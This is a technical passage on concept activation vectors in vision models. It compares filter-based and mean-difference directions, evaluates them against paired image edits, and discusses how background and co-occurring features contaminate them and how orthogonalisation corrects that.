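This result does not apply directly to the pattern-CAV, although that is also a single linear pattern. A straight line may poorly describe the relation between a neuron's inputs and its sum, because the sum varies continuously. But an artifact label has only two values, so a line can always pass exactly through the two class means. Nonlinearity can still matter for a pattern-CAV if the artifact changes the activations of different images in different ways, because the class means capture only the average change.

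### Scale and correlated noise

Pahde and colleagues prove two results about how filter-CAVs diverge from an artifact's direction. One concerns neurons on different scales. Suppose that someone multiplies neuron $k$'s activations by $\gamma$. Dividing the weight $w_k$ by $\gamma$ then leaves every score unchanged, because

$$\frac{w_k}{\gamma}\,(\gamma a_k) = w_k a_k .$$

The predicted probabilities and the likelihood of the data also stay the same, so if $w$ was the best solution for unpenalised logistic regression before the scaling, the adjusted weights are the best solution afterwards.

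The artifact's effect on the neuron grows by the factor $\gamma$, while the filter's weight on that neuron shrinks. In the example with two neurons, scaling the first by 10 turns the filter into $(0.06, -0.5)$. Its cosine similarity with the artifact's direction falls from 0.77 to 0.12, but its AUC stays at 0.95, so measuring detection accuracy would not reveal the problem.

In their own simulation of scaling, Pahde and colleagues use a factor of 1,000 and leave out the shared noise. The ideal filter is then $(1, 0)$. Scaling would not change its direction, but weights fitted to a finite sample never match it exactly. Weights of $(1, 0.02)$, for example, would become $(0.001, 0.02)$, which is almost at right angles to the artifact. The proof does not cover penalised classifiers, whose solutions depend on scale in a more complicated way. Rescaling the activations before training can reduce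 the problem, but Pahde and colleagues observe that people commonly skip this step when they compute CAVs.

The other result concerns correlated noise. Every weight vector of the form $(1, w_2)$ keeps the class means 1 apart in the simulation, so the choice of $w_2$ affects only the variance of the scores. That variance is smallest at

$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau},$$

which equals $-0.83$ for the values above. It is zero only if $\tau$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, that is, if the shared noise runs parallel or perpendicular to the artifact's direction. At every other angle, the vector with the smallest variance tilts away from the artifact.

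The remaining step is to show that training favours a smaller variance. Logistic regression maximises the log-likelihood, which is a sum of concave functions of the scores. Spreading out the scores around the same mean lowers the expected value of a concave function, so of two weight vectors with the same mean scores, the one with less variance has the higher expected log-likelihood. For an SVM that separates the classes perfectly, the margin depends on the most extreme scores in each class, and these lie closer to the class mean when the variance is small. Pahde and colleagues show that the tilted vector has the larger expected margin once the sample is big enough. With only two neurons, though, a large sample with Gaussian noise will contain points that no straight line can separate. The SVM argument suits real layers better, since they often have more neurons than there are labelled images.

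An SVM's direction can also be wrong without correlated noise. Pahde and colleagues simulated two round clusters of points, for which the ideal filter and the pattern coincide. As they increased the noise until the clusters overlapped, the SVM's direction drifted and varied between random samples, while the pattern-CAV's direction stayed accurate. They used a hard-margin SVM, which allows no errors and so has no valid solution for overlapping clusters. The soft-margin SVM that people normally use for CAVs might have done better.

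### More than a thousand dimensions

Real layers have far more than two neurons, so Pahde and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,024 dimensions. They placed the concept's signal in the first dimension, then added the rotating noise and 100 more distractor signals in randomly chosen dimensions. The pattern-CAV kept a high cosine similarity with the true direction at every rotation, while the rotated noise pulled the SVM's vector away, as in two dimensions.

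Class means are correct on average when the distractors are independent of the concept label, as they are in this simulation. If distractors accompany the artifact, a classifier's weights can be closer to the true direction, as a later section explains.

High dimensions also make sampling error more important for class means. If each of $m$ neurons has independent noise of variance $s^2$ and the artifact's effect has length 1, the small errors in the separate entries add up, and the expected cosine similarity is roughly

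$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + m s^2\left(\frac{1}{n^+} + \frac{1}{n^-}\right)}} .$$

For $m = 1{,}024$ and $s^2 = 0.1$, this is 0.91 with 1,000 images in each class and 0.57 with 100. The class-mean vector avoids the systematic tilt of a filter, but it can still be far from the artifact's direction when there are few images.

### Choosing by purpose

Pahde and colleagues recommend filter-CAVs for deciding whether an image contains a concept. Their example is the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which replaces the last part of a trained network with one that is easier to interpret. It projects each activation onto a set of CAVs, one for each concept, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the resulting scores. This classifier can compensate for CAVs that point in slightly wrong directions, but it needs scores that separate images with a concept from images without it.

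The pattern is the better choice for predicting what would happen if the artifact were added or removed. Suppose that the model head in the example depends only on the second neuron. The artifact doesn't affect that neuron, so it can't affect the prediction, and moving an activation along the pattern, $(1, 0)$, doesn't change the prediction either. Moving it along the filter lowers the second neuron's activation and changes the prediction, which would wrongly suggest that the artifact influences it. Measuring and correcting a model's reliance on an artifact both involve moving activations along a vector in this way.

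An engineer can also compute a filter from a pattern. Haufe and colleagues point out that solving the conversion formula for $w$ gives, up to length, $w = \Sigma_x^{-1} a$. This helps when the artifact looks the same in two collections of images but the distractors differ. The engineer can keep the pattern from the first collection and compute a new filter from the covariance of the second, without needing artifact labels for the second. The inverse exists only if there are more images than neurons, so for most layers the covariance matrix would need a penalty like the one in ridge regression.

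### Learning both directions together

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) presents a method that learns a filter (the "decoding direction") and a pattern (the "encoding direction") for each concept without concept labels. The method works on the activations at individual grid positions, each corresponding to an image patch. The decoding direction identifies the patches that contain the concept, and moving activations along the encoding direction tests how the prediction responds.

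With both directions, they can estimate how much a concept contributed to a prediction at each patch. In networks that average over the grid just before a final linear layer, the contribution is the product of two numbers. The first is the dot product of the class's weights with the encoding direction, which gives the concept's effect on that class. The second is the amount of the concept in the patch minus the amount in a baseline that represents an uncertain prediction. The decoding direction extracts the amount in the patch.

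Doumanoglou and colleagues find decoding directions by grouping activations into clusters so that each patch belongs to only a few. They then estimate encoding directions from the covariance between the activations and the filter's scores, as Haufe and colleagues do, but only over patches that contain the concept, where the amount of the concept still varies. They do this because some concepts exclude each other. If a patch that shows a car never shows a tree, the covariance for "car" over all patches also picks up "not tree". A pattern-CAV from yes/no labels can't use this solution, because the label is 1 for every image with the artifact.

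Suppose every patch shows exactly one of three equally common concepts and the encoding directions are at right angles. The class-mean vector for one concept is its own encoding direction minus half of each of the other two, and its cosine similarity with the encoding direction is 0.82. For an artifact, however, that mixture may be what an engineer wants. A band-aid covers the skin beneath it, so adding one to an image also removes skin from the activation.

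Another part of the training keeps each filter at right angles to the other concepts' patterns, so that its scores reflect only one concept. The method also shifts activations to the point where no filter's score indicates either the presence or absence of its concept, and adjusts the directions so that the model head's prediction there is as uncertain as possible. This favours concepts that the network uses.

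Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on synthetic activations with eight dimensions, three concepts and two distractors. When they supplied the true amounts of each concept, the covariance over all patches gave unreliable directions, while the covariance over patches with the concept recovered the true directions perfectly. The full method also recovered all three encoding directions without being given those amounts, and each filter detected exactly one concept. Without the right-angle condition, the estimated encoding directions were worse. The data came from the same linear model that the method assumes, so the test shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. In real networks the true directions are unknown, although one can insert an artifact into an image and measure how the activation changes.

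## Checking that the vector points at the artifact

Class means and classifier weights can both give a vector that represents something other than the artifact. If an engineer can add the artifact to an image, they can check the vector by measuring how the activation changes. Let $x_i^-$ be an image without the artifact and $x_i^+$ the same image with it. The paired difference is

$$d_i = a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-).$$

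The rest of the image stays the same, so $d_i$ contains only the effect of the artifact, including the loss of whatever it covers. Pahde and colleagues treat $d_i$ as the true concept direction for image $i$. The alignment of a CAV $h$ is its average cosine similarity with the paired differences of $n$ images:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h^\top d_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

Alignment is 1 if $h$ points along the change in every image, and close to 0 if $h$ is unrelated to the changes. The team also measured separability, the AUC of the activations' projections onto $h$.

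### Three datasets with a known concept

The test requires two versions of each image, so Pahde and colleagues prepared three datasets in which they controlled the concept themselves.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Concept | Images that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 25,331 | Eight types of skin lesion | Timestamp | 1% of melanomas |
| Pediatric Bone Age | 12,611 | Five age ranges, judged from X-rays of hands | Increased brightness | 20% of one age range |
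| FunnyBirds | 6,000 | Ten kinds of synthetic bird | The part that defines the class | Every image of the class |

The brightened X-rays are in the 92-to-137-month range. Brightness affects the whole image, so this dataset tests a concept with no particular location.

FunnyBirds, a program by Hesse and colleagues, draws birds from five parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. In Pahde and colleagues' version, a particular beak defines each of four classes and a particular wing defines each of the other six. The program picks all other parts at random. The defining part is a valid feature and not an artifact, but it is useful for testing because a network can't learn the classes without it.

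For the first two datasets, making a pair means stamping or brightening an image. For FunnyBirds, the program draws the same bird again with a randomly chosen replacement for the defining part. The paired difference measures the change from another beak to the defining one, so it depends partly on which replacement the program picked.

Real artifacts are harder to insert. To paste band-aids into other ISIC2019 images, the team cut them out along automatically drawn outlines. In an earlier version of the paper, Pahde and colleagues warn that evaluation with such outlines is error-prone. For example, if an outline is too wide, the pasted region includes another patient's skin, which also affects the paired difference.

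### Alignment and separability in real networks

In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern-CAV was better aligned than the SVM's filter-CAV, while the filter-CAV had the higher separability. The same trends appeared in five other convolutional networks on all three datasets, and in ResNet50 on the two medical datasets. They also held for filter-CAVs from logistic, ridge and lasso regression.

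Most of the filter-CAVs classified more than 90% of unseen FunnyBirds test images correctly, so failed training does not explain their lower alignment. Filters separate better because they also cancel distractors. An engineer who chose between CAVs by detection accuracy would therefore tend to pick the one further from the concept's direction.

The previous section showed that a filter's weight on a neuron shrinks as the neuron's scale grows. Pahde and colleagues looked for this effect in VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0 by comparing each CAV with the true direction one neuron at a time. The filter-CAVs' errors were larger for neurons with higher variance, while the pattern-CAVs' errors showed no such trend.

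The team tried centring, which subtracts each neuron's mean, and max-scaling, which divides activations by their maximum, separately and together. As expected, rescaling the activations before training improved the alignment of the filter-CAVs in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, but the pattern-CAV was still better aligned under every treatment. Pattern-CAVs were also better aligned in eight other networks, including two transformers, which the team tested at a single layer.

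Pahde and colleagues report that preprocessing made no difference to the pattern-CAV. This is always true for centring, but it is true for max-scaling only if all neurons have the same scaling factor or the engineer undoes the scaling in the finished vector.

### Looking at the largest entries

Researchers can also inspect a CAV by eye. Pahde and colleagues took the neurons with the largest absolute entries in each timestamp CAV, retrieved the images in which those neurons contributed most to the prediction, and cropped each image to the region relevant to the neuron. The crops for the pattern-CAV mainly showed the timestamp, while some of the crops for the filter-CAVs showed unrelated parts of the image. The top neurons also made up a larger share of the pattern-CAV than of the filter-CAVs.

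This inspection is more informative for a pattern than for a filter, because a large filter weight may belong to a neuron that only helps cancel a distractor such as hair. If the crops are unrelated to the timestamp, the filter-CAV therefore describes the timestamp poorly, but the classifier may still be detecting the right thing.

### Directions found without labels

Some methods, such as CRAFT by Fel and colleagues, find directions without concept labels. CRAFT arranges the activations of many images in a matrix and approximates it by combining a small number of non-negative directions. Pahde and colleagues applied it to the penultimate layer of the VGG16 trained on timestamped lesions. The best CRAFT direction was better aligned with the timestamp than the SVM's filter-CAV, even though the SVM had labels, but less well aligned than the pattern-CAV.

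The comparison gives CRAFT an advantage, because the team chose the best of CRAFT's directions by comparing them all with the paired differences. Without such pairs, a person has to inspect the directions and decide which one, if any, represents the artifact. CRAFT groups activations by their statistics, so it may not produce a direction that corresponds to the timestamp.

### Why the measure favours class means

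Alignment is not a neutral way to compare methods. The average of the paired differences is itself a difference of means:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a(x_i^-).$$

If an engineer computes the pattern-CAV from these same pairs, it is exactly this average. To see what follows, write the alignment as

$$\frac{h^\top u}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

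The alignment is largest when $h$ points along $u$, the average of the paired differences after each has been scaled to length 1. If the paired differences all have the same length, $u$ points in the same direction as their plain average. The pattern-CAV would then be mathematically guaranteed to have the highest alignment of any vector.

Pahde and colleagues do not say in their description of the test whether they fitted the CAVs to the same pairs. Using separate images would remove only part of the class-mean vector's advantage. Suppose the engineer inserts a timestamp into a random selection of melanoma images and compares them with other melanoma images. The class-mean vector still equals the average paired difference in expectation, because the two groups differ systematically only in the timestamp. But sampling error can make it do worse than other CAVs, especially if there are few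 timestamped images. In the experiment described earlier, the pattern-CAV stayed ahead as the number of known timestamp images shrank.

The paired difference is still a well-justified reference because it measures how the artifact changes an activation, which an engineer needs to know to undo the change. Class means estimate this difference well when the artifact is inserted at random, but that follows largely from the definition. The experiments add evidence that filter-CAVs miss this direction in trained networks, at every layer tested, and that the usual rescaling doesn't close the gap.

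By the formula, alignment also cannot exceed the length of $u$. For many images, the square of this length is approximately the average cosine similarity between two images' paired differences. If that average is 0.25, no CAV can have an alignment above about 0.5. Low alignment may therefore mean that the artifact changes different images in different ways, as a band-aid in varying positions does when the engineer flattens the activations. Comparing a CAV's alignment with the length of $u$ distinguishes this problem from a badly estimated vector. The engineer should make this comparison on images that were not used to compute the CAV.

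Several other tests do not rely on paired differences. After using a CAV to correct a model, Pahde and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on images with the artifact and the share of an attribution heatmap that fell on the artifact. Neither measurement is defined in a way that favors class means. They also calculated TCAV scores for the corrected models, but they used the paired difference as the direction, so those scores, like alignment, depend on taking the paired difference as the true direction.

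### Concepts that come with a background

The controlled medical datasets have another advantage for class means: the researchers chose which melanomas received a timestamp, so other features should not correlate with the timestamp within that class. In ordinary photographs, concepts usually appear with related features. For example, horses tend to stand in pastures, and cars on roads. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined whether CAVs represent the object or its surroundings.

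They used ResNet50, trained on everyday photographs, and 148 kinds of object from a dataset in which people had outlined each object. For each kind, they trained an unpenalised logistic regression on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. Every training set could be separated perfectly. The resulting filter-CAVs averaged 81% accuracy on new images.

They then built a second CAV for each object without using any image of the object. For "horse", the procedure was as follows:

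1. Run the first classifier on images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
2. Train a second classifier to separate these false positives from other images without horses.
3. Test the second classifier on images with and without real horses.

The second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, and their weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the first classifiers' weights. By comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the first classifiers' accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object.

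The numbers support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because the first classifier selects the training images for the second. Suppose that the activations of images without horses are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the first classifier has weights $w$. Selecting the images with high scores shifts their mean activation by a multiple of $\Sigma w$. The best linear classifier for telling them from the other images multiplies this shift by the inverse covariance, which gives

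$$\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma w = w .$$

With enough data, the second classifier would reproduce the first even if $w$ represented horses perfectly and the false positives were due to noise. So the high similarity doesn't show that $w$ represents the background.

The content of the false positives is better evidence. Those for "car" included roads and buildings, and the sky seemed to matter for "building". Synthetic images that the team optimised to match the "car" vector also contained vegetation and pieces of road. These features became much less prominent when the team subtracted the "car" vector's component along the "building" vector.

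### Measuring the influence of the background

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared five kinds of CAV: filter, pattern, segmentation, mixed and joint. A segmentation-CAV learns to predict whether the object is present at each position of the layer's grid, so training it requires outlines of the object. A mixed CAV is the average of a filter-CAV and a segmentation-CAV, and a joint CAV is trained on both of their tasks at once.

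They used three groups of measures besides ordinary accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they replaced with random images that don't contain the object. A CAV that depends on pasture to detect horses should do badly on these.

The segmentation score shows how much of the evidence for an object comes from the object itself. For a layer with $K$ grid positions, the classifier's score is the sum over positions $p$ of

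$$\phi_p = \frac{b}{K} + \sum_c h_{cp}\,a_{cp}(x),$$

where $c$ runs over the channels and $b$ is the classifier's constant term. The segmentation score is the share of the positive $\phi_p$ that falls inside the object's outline. Maps of these values revealed a cue that the team had missed with other visualisations. Several CAVs for "building" responded to the upper corners of an image, possibly to check for sky.

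Robustness measures whether a CAV ignores changes that leave the object in place. If such a change moves the activation of image $i$ by $\Delta_i$, robustness is

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|h^\top \Delta_i|}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert \Delta_i\rVert}.$$

The changes were mirroring the image, removing its colour, adding noise and replacing the background. These leave the concept the same, whereas the paired-difference test changes only the concept.

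| Kind of CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 | 0.957 |
| Joint | 0.815 | 0.544 | 0.147 | 0.961 |

These are averages over the objects and five repetitions, with flattened activations. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so neither filter-CAVs nor pattern-CAVs did much better than chance once the background was random. Pattern-CAVs had the lowest hard accuracy and the lowest robustness to all four changes. Pooling the activations over the grid increased the average hard accuracy of all five kinds, but pattern-CAVs improved only from 0.535 to 0.539 and remained last.

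Part of the fall in accuracy may be because objects look unnatural on random backgrounds. But Segmentation-CAVs lost much less accuracy on the same images, falling from 0.633 to 0.590, which suggests that the other CAVs had depended on the background.

The robustness measure favours filters, much as alignment favours class means. High robustness is desirable in a detector, but it is weak evidence that a vector points at the concept. In the earlier example with two neurons, the artifact's direction is $(1, 0)$ and the shared noise moves activations along $(1, 1)$. If a new background also changes activations along $(1, 1)$, the artifact's true direction has a robustness of only 0.29, while the filter $(0.6, -0.5)$ reaches 0.91 because training has turned it away from the noise. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 1, since it is nearly at right angles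 to almost any change.

Hard accuracy and the segmentation score are more of a problem for pattern-CAVs. They show that averaging does not protect against features that accompany the concept. The team did not measure paired differences, so these results don't show which CAV is closer to the change that inserting a horse would cause.

Adding more images of the same kind does not solve this problem for class means. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the training set from 10 to 250 images per group, the filter-CAVs' accuracy kept improving, while the pattern-CAVs started well and then stayed about the same. Their explanation is that any one image has little influence on an average. If 99 of 100 horses stand in a pasture, the mean activation contains nearly the full effect of the pasture, whereas a classifier can adjust its weights to the one exception.

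With only 10 images per group, the two kinds of CAV were almost identical. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend pattern-CAVs when labelled images are scarce and filter-CAVs when they are plentiful. They also suggest that pattern-CAVs may suit removing bias from models, because these vectors capture everything that correlates with the unwanted concept. This could be a drawback for a skin-cancer model. If rulers tend to appear with large lesions, the ruler vector could include lesion size, and an engineer who used it to remove the influence of rulers would also suppress a feature that the model needs.

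## When the artifact co-occurs with other features

A ruler vector would include lesion size because a class-mean vector contains every feature whose frequency differs between the two groups of images. The earlier formula for the class label gains one term for each such feature $j$:

$$h = h^* + \sum_j (p_j^+ - p_j^-)\,c_j ,$$

where $c_j$ is the feature's effect on the activation, and $p_j^+$ and $p_j^-$ are its shares in the groups with and without the artifact. The proof by Pahde and colleagues that noise averages out covers only variation that is independent of the artifact label, so it doesn't apply to lesion size.

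### An example with one accompanying feature

Suppose the artifact adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations of two neurons and feature B adds $(0, 1)$. B appears in 80% of the images with the artifact and 20% of the others. The class means then differ by 1 in the first neuron and by $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ in the second, so the class-mean vector is $(1, 0.6)$. Its cosine similarity with the artifact's direction is $1/\sqrt{1.36} = 0.86$, an angle of 31 degrees.

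Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the same difference by the inverse of the covariance within the groups. Each group contains some images with B and some without, which adds $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ to the variance of the second neuron:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.26 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.6\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}10\\2.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine similarity is now 0.97, an angle of 13 degrees, so the classifier's direction is closer to the artifact. The classifier gives B little weight because B is an unreliable sign of the artifact, since a fifth of the artifact images lack it and a fifth of the others have it. Variation within the groups turns the classifier away from B here, whereas it turned the classifier away from the artifact in the earlier example with rotated noise. The class means do not depend on this variation.

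The classifier's advantage depends on how closely B follows the artifact.

| B in images with / without the artifact | Cosine, class means | Cosine, linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the last row, B is constant within each group, and nothing in the images or their labels distinguishes B from the artifact. Other noise also reduces the discriminant's advantage. With a noise variance of 1, its cosine similarity in the 80/20 case falls to 0.89.

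Classifier weights therefore also contain some of B, and Nicolson and colleagues observed this in trained networks. They generated three datasets of simple shapes and trained a network on each. In the first dataset, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, every red shape was a triangle, and in the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The filter-CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

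In the second network, "red" also received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which is defined by stripes and shape alone. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the score to the overlap between the vectors, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. This is not conclusive, since a network that used red as additional evidence for a triangle could also have classified them all correctly.

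It is unclear how much of the classifier's advantage remains in practice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pattern-CAVs and filter-CAVs for objects in photographs were surprisingly similar, and that their visualisations were usually indistinguishable.

### Changing the images behind the means

The easiest remedy is to take the images with and without the artifact from the same class, as described earlier. Delzer and Bender add that both groups must be representative of that class. For example, if clinicians place rulers beside the larger melanomas, a vector computed only from melanomas still includes lesion size. Using one class also leaves fewer images, which is a problem when nearly every image of the class contains the artifact.

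If the images are labeled for B, an engineer can balance the groups on it. Suppose each group in the 80/20 example has 100 images. Discarding images until each combination of artifact and B has 20 leaves 80 of the original 200. Another method keeps all 200 by computing one class-mean vector from the images with B and another from those without, then averaging the two. B is constant within each comparison, so it cancels. If the remaining noise in a neuron has standard deviation $s$, the sampling error of an entry is $0.18s$ with this method, $0.22s$ after discarding images and $0.14s$ with no balancing. The error added by balancing rises steeply as B follows the artifact more closely. At 99/1, each of the two comparisons has only one image on one side.

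With ten yes/no features there are 1,024 combinations, and many will be empty. The regression behind the pattern-CAV extends to this case. With a second label $u$ for feature B, the model becomes

$$a(x) \approx t\,h + u\,g + b ,$$

and least squares estimates the effects of the artifact and of B together. In the example, with groups of equal size, the simple mean difference for the artifact is $h + 0.6g = (1, 0.6)$ and the one for B is $g + 0.6h = (0.6, 1)$. Solving these two equations gives $h = (1, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$. The method works for any angle between $h$ and $g$, but it assumes that the two effects add up, and it fails if the artifact and B always occur together.

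Both methods correct only for labeled features. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of number concepts in vision models, notes that two images can rarely be matched on everything except the concept being studied. For example, a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width. Its approximate solution is to pair images from the two groups to minimize the total distance between paired embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent the images.

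Such pairing does nothing for a class-mean vector if it uses every image exactly once. The average difference over the pairs is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \left(a(x^+_{k}) - a(x^-_{\pi(k)})\right) = \bar a^+ - \bar a^- ,$$

whichever partner $\pi(k)$ each image gets. To change the vector, an engineer has to drop the badly matched pairs or use some images more than once. Even then, images that are close in activation space need not agree on lesion size.

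Editing the artifact into or out of an image produces much better pairs. Lesion size cancels in the paired differences, even if nobody has labeled or noticed it. However, the edits can leave traces, such as the outline of a pasted band-aid or a blur where a ruler used to be. These traces appear in only one version of each pair, so they enter the vector just as B did. Pasting a patch of plain skin with the same outline into the other version would make some of them cancel too.

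Mean-difference directions in language models have the same problem, but pairs are easier to construct with text than with images. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the direction that represents declining to answer. Earlier work had compared queries from separately collected datasets, so the direction could also reflect any other difference between the datasets. The study instead uses a language model to replace the phrase that causes the refusal with an empty slot, then fills the slot with a phrase that has the opposite effect, so the two queries differ only in that phrase.

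### Orthogonalising several vectors together

Pahde and colleagues left separating correlated directions to future work. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025), which Pahde co-authored, presents a method for doing this. The method needs labels for several concepts but no new or edited images. It starts from the pattern-CAVs and adjusts them jointly until they are close to perpendicular.

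Let the rows of a matrix $C$ be the CAVs of $n$ concepts, scaled to length 1. The entries of $CC^\top$ are then the cosine similarities between pairs of CAVs. The method minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I_n \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}$ is the squared error of the pattern-CAV regressions and $I_n$ is the identity matrix. The second term adds up the squared cosine similarities of all pairs, so it penalises opposite directions as well as similar ones. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between fitting the activations and making the vectors perpendicular. A further setting, $\beta$, multiplies the entries of chosen pairs before squaring, so $\beta = 100$ increases a pair's penalty 10,000 times.

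In the 80/20 example, the class-mean vectors for the artifact and B are $(1, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.88. The two are mirror images, so adjusting both equally to make them perpendicular turns each by 31 degrees and gives the true directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead suggest subtracting unwanted vectors from a CAV one after another, which overcorrects here because B's vector contains some of the artifact. Removing the component of $(1, 0.6)$ along $(0.6, 1)$ leaves a multiple of $(1, -0.6)$, which is still 31 degrees from the artifact's true direction, but on the other side.

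Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with VGG16 and ResNet18. The first, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes, many of which occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones. The networks learned to recognise blond hair in these photographs. The second was a 50-class version of FunnyBirds in which each type of beak came with a particular tail 70% of the time. The team computed pattern-CAVs at the last convolutional layer and adjusted them for 300 rounds of training.

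The CAVs became perpendicular or nearly so in every experiment. Their average AUC usually rose at first, then declined and settled slightly below its starting value. Individual concepts differed from the average. In VGG16, AUC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young", and barely changed for "black hair". A separate test on CelebA started from random vectors and varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$. Values between $10^{-4}$ and 1 gave perpendicular vectors and a slightly higher AUC than no penalty, while much larger values reduced AUC drastically.

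The team uses AUC as a proxy for whether a CAV points in the right direction, but AUC is a poor measure of this. In the 80/20 example, the contaminated vector $(1, 0.6)$ has an AUC of 0.982 and the artifact's true direction has 0.987, so a 31-degree error lowers AUC by only 0.005. The overcorrected vector $(1, -0.6)$ is also off by 31 degrees, but its AUC is 0.85. The team could have measured alignment in FunnyBirds but reports no such test.

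The team also tested more directly what the vectors represent by adding multiples of the "necktie" vector to the internal representation of a diffusion autoencoder, a generative network that encodes an image and can decode a modified version of it. In the examples they show, the original vector added moustaches and glasses along with the tie, while the adjusted one added mainly the tie. The adjustment also changed the heatmaps for "blond hair" and "necktie", which rarely occur together. Before the adjustment, each concept's heatmap showed negative relevance in the other's region, and the adjustment greatly reduced it.

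The shortcut experiment most closely resembles a problem an engineer would face. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the blond faces and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the timestamp would often appear with a harmless feature. They trained a VGG16 on this data and computed pattern-CAVs for the 40 attributes, the timestamp and the box. Then they corrected the network with P-ClArC, which removes each activation's component along the timestamp vector.

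The uncorrected network did much worse on the biased test set, where every image has a timestamp, than on the clean one. Correcting it with the original vector slightly improved accuracy on the biased set but significantly reduced accuracy on the clean set. With the adjusted vector, the network did well on both. The adjusted vector's heatmap also had more of its relevance on the timestamp, while the original vector's heatmap highlighted the box as well.

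This result shows that contamination causes damage and that orthogonalising can repair it. It doesn't show that orthogonalising is better than the simpler remedies, because the only comparison is with unadjusted pattern-CAVs. The team also doesn't mention taking both groups from one class. If 15% of the faces were blond, 93% of the timestamped images would show blond hair, against 10% of the others. The original timestamp vector would then contain $0.84$ times the effect of blond hair, which is the feature the network needs. Comparing blond faces with and without the timestamp would have removed the effect of hair without any new labels, but not the effect of the box.

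### When the directions really overlap

Two CAVs can be similar because their concepts occur together in the images, or because the network represents the concepts with some of the same neurons. The similarity alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose two concepts occur independently but their true directions have a cosine similarity of 0.88. The class-mean vectors are then correct, and they look exactly like those in the 80/20 example. Orthogonalising them would again turn each by 31 degrees, but this time away from its true direction.

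With a moderate overlap, whether orthogonalising helps depends on how strongly the concepts co-occur. If the true directions are 60 degrees apart and the two effects are equally strong, orthogonalising leaves each vector 15 degrees off. When B appears in 80% of one group and 20% of the other, the class-mean vector is 22 degrees off, so orthogonalising improves it. At 60% and 40%, the class-mean vector is only 9 degrees off, and orthogonalising makes it worse. The regression on both labels gives the right directions in all these cases.

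A classifier can make the same mistake, because discounting B pushes its weights towards a right angle with B's direction. With the same 60-degree angle, B in 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and a noise variance of only 0.01, the discriminant's cosine similarity with the artifact is 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the class-mean vector.

Some CelebA attributes, such as "no beard" and "goatee", can't sensibly have perpendicular vectors, because adding a goatee to a face makes "no beard" false. A goatee vector that leaves "no beard" unchanged does not describe how the activation changes when a goatee is added. Nicolson and colleagues give the milder example of blue and the sky, which they consider inherently linked. They also found that CAVs for different colours pointed in partly opposite directions, so that "red" included "not blue" and "not green". Each shape had a single colour, so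 painting a blue shape red does remove blue, and a penalty on negative similarities would delete a real part of the change.

The choice of comparison images can also make CAVs similar. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for regular and irregular vascular structures in skin lesions, using the same set of images without such structures for both. The two CAVs were more similar to each other than to most other CAVs, even though the concepts are opposites. This was no longer true when random images replaced the shared set. Class means have the same problem, because $\bar a_1 - \bar a_0$ and $\bar a_2 - \bar a_0$ both subtract the same comparison mean, $\bar a_0$. If the three means are equally far apart, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even when the two concepts don't co-occur. Changing the comparison set addresses this better than orthogonalising the vectors.

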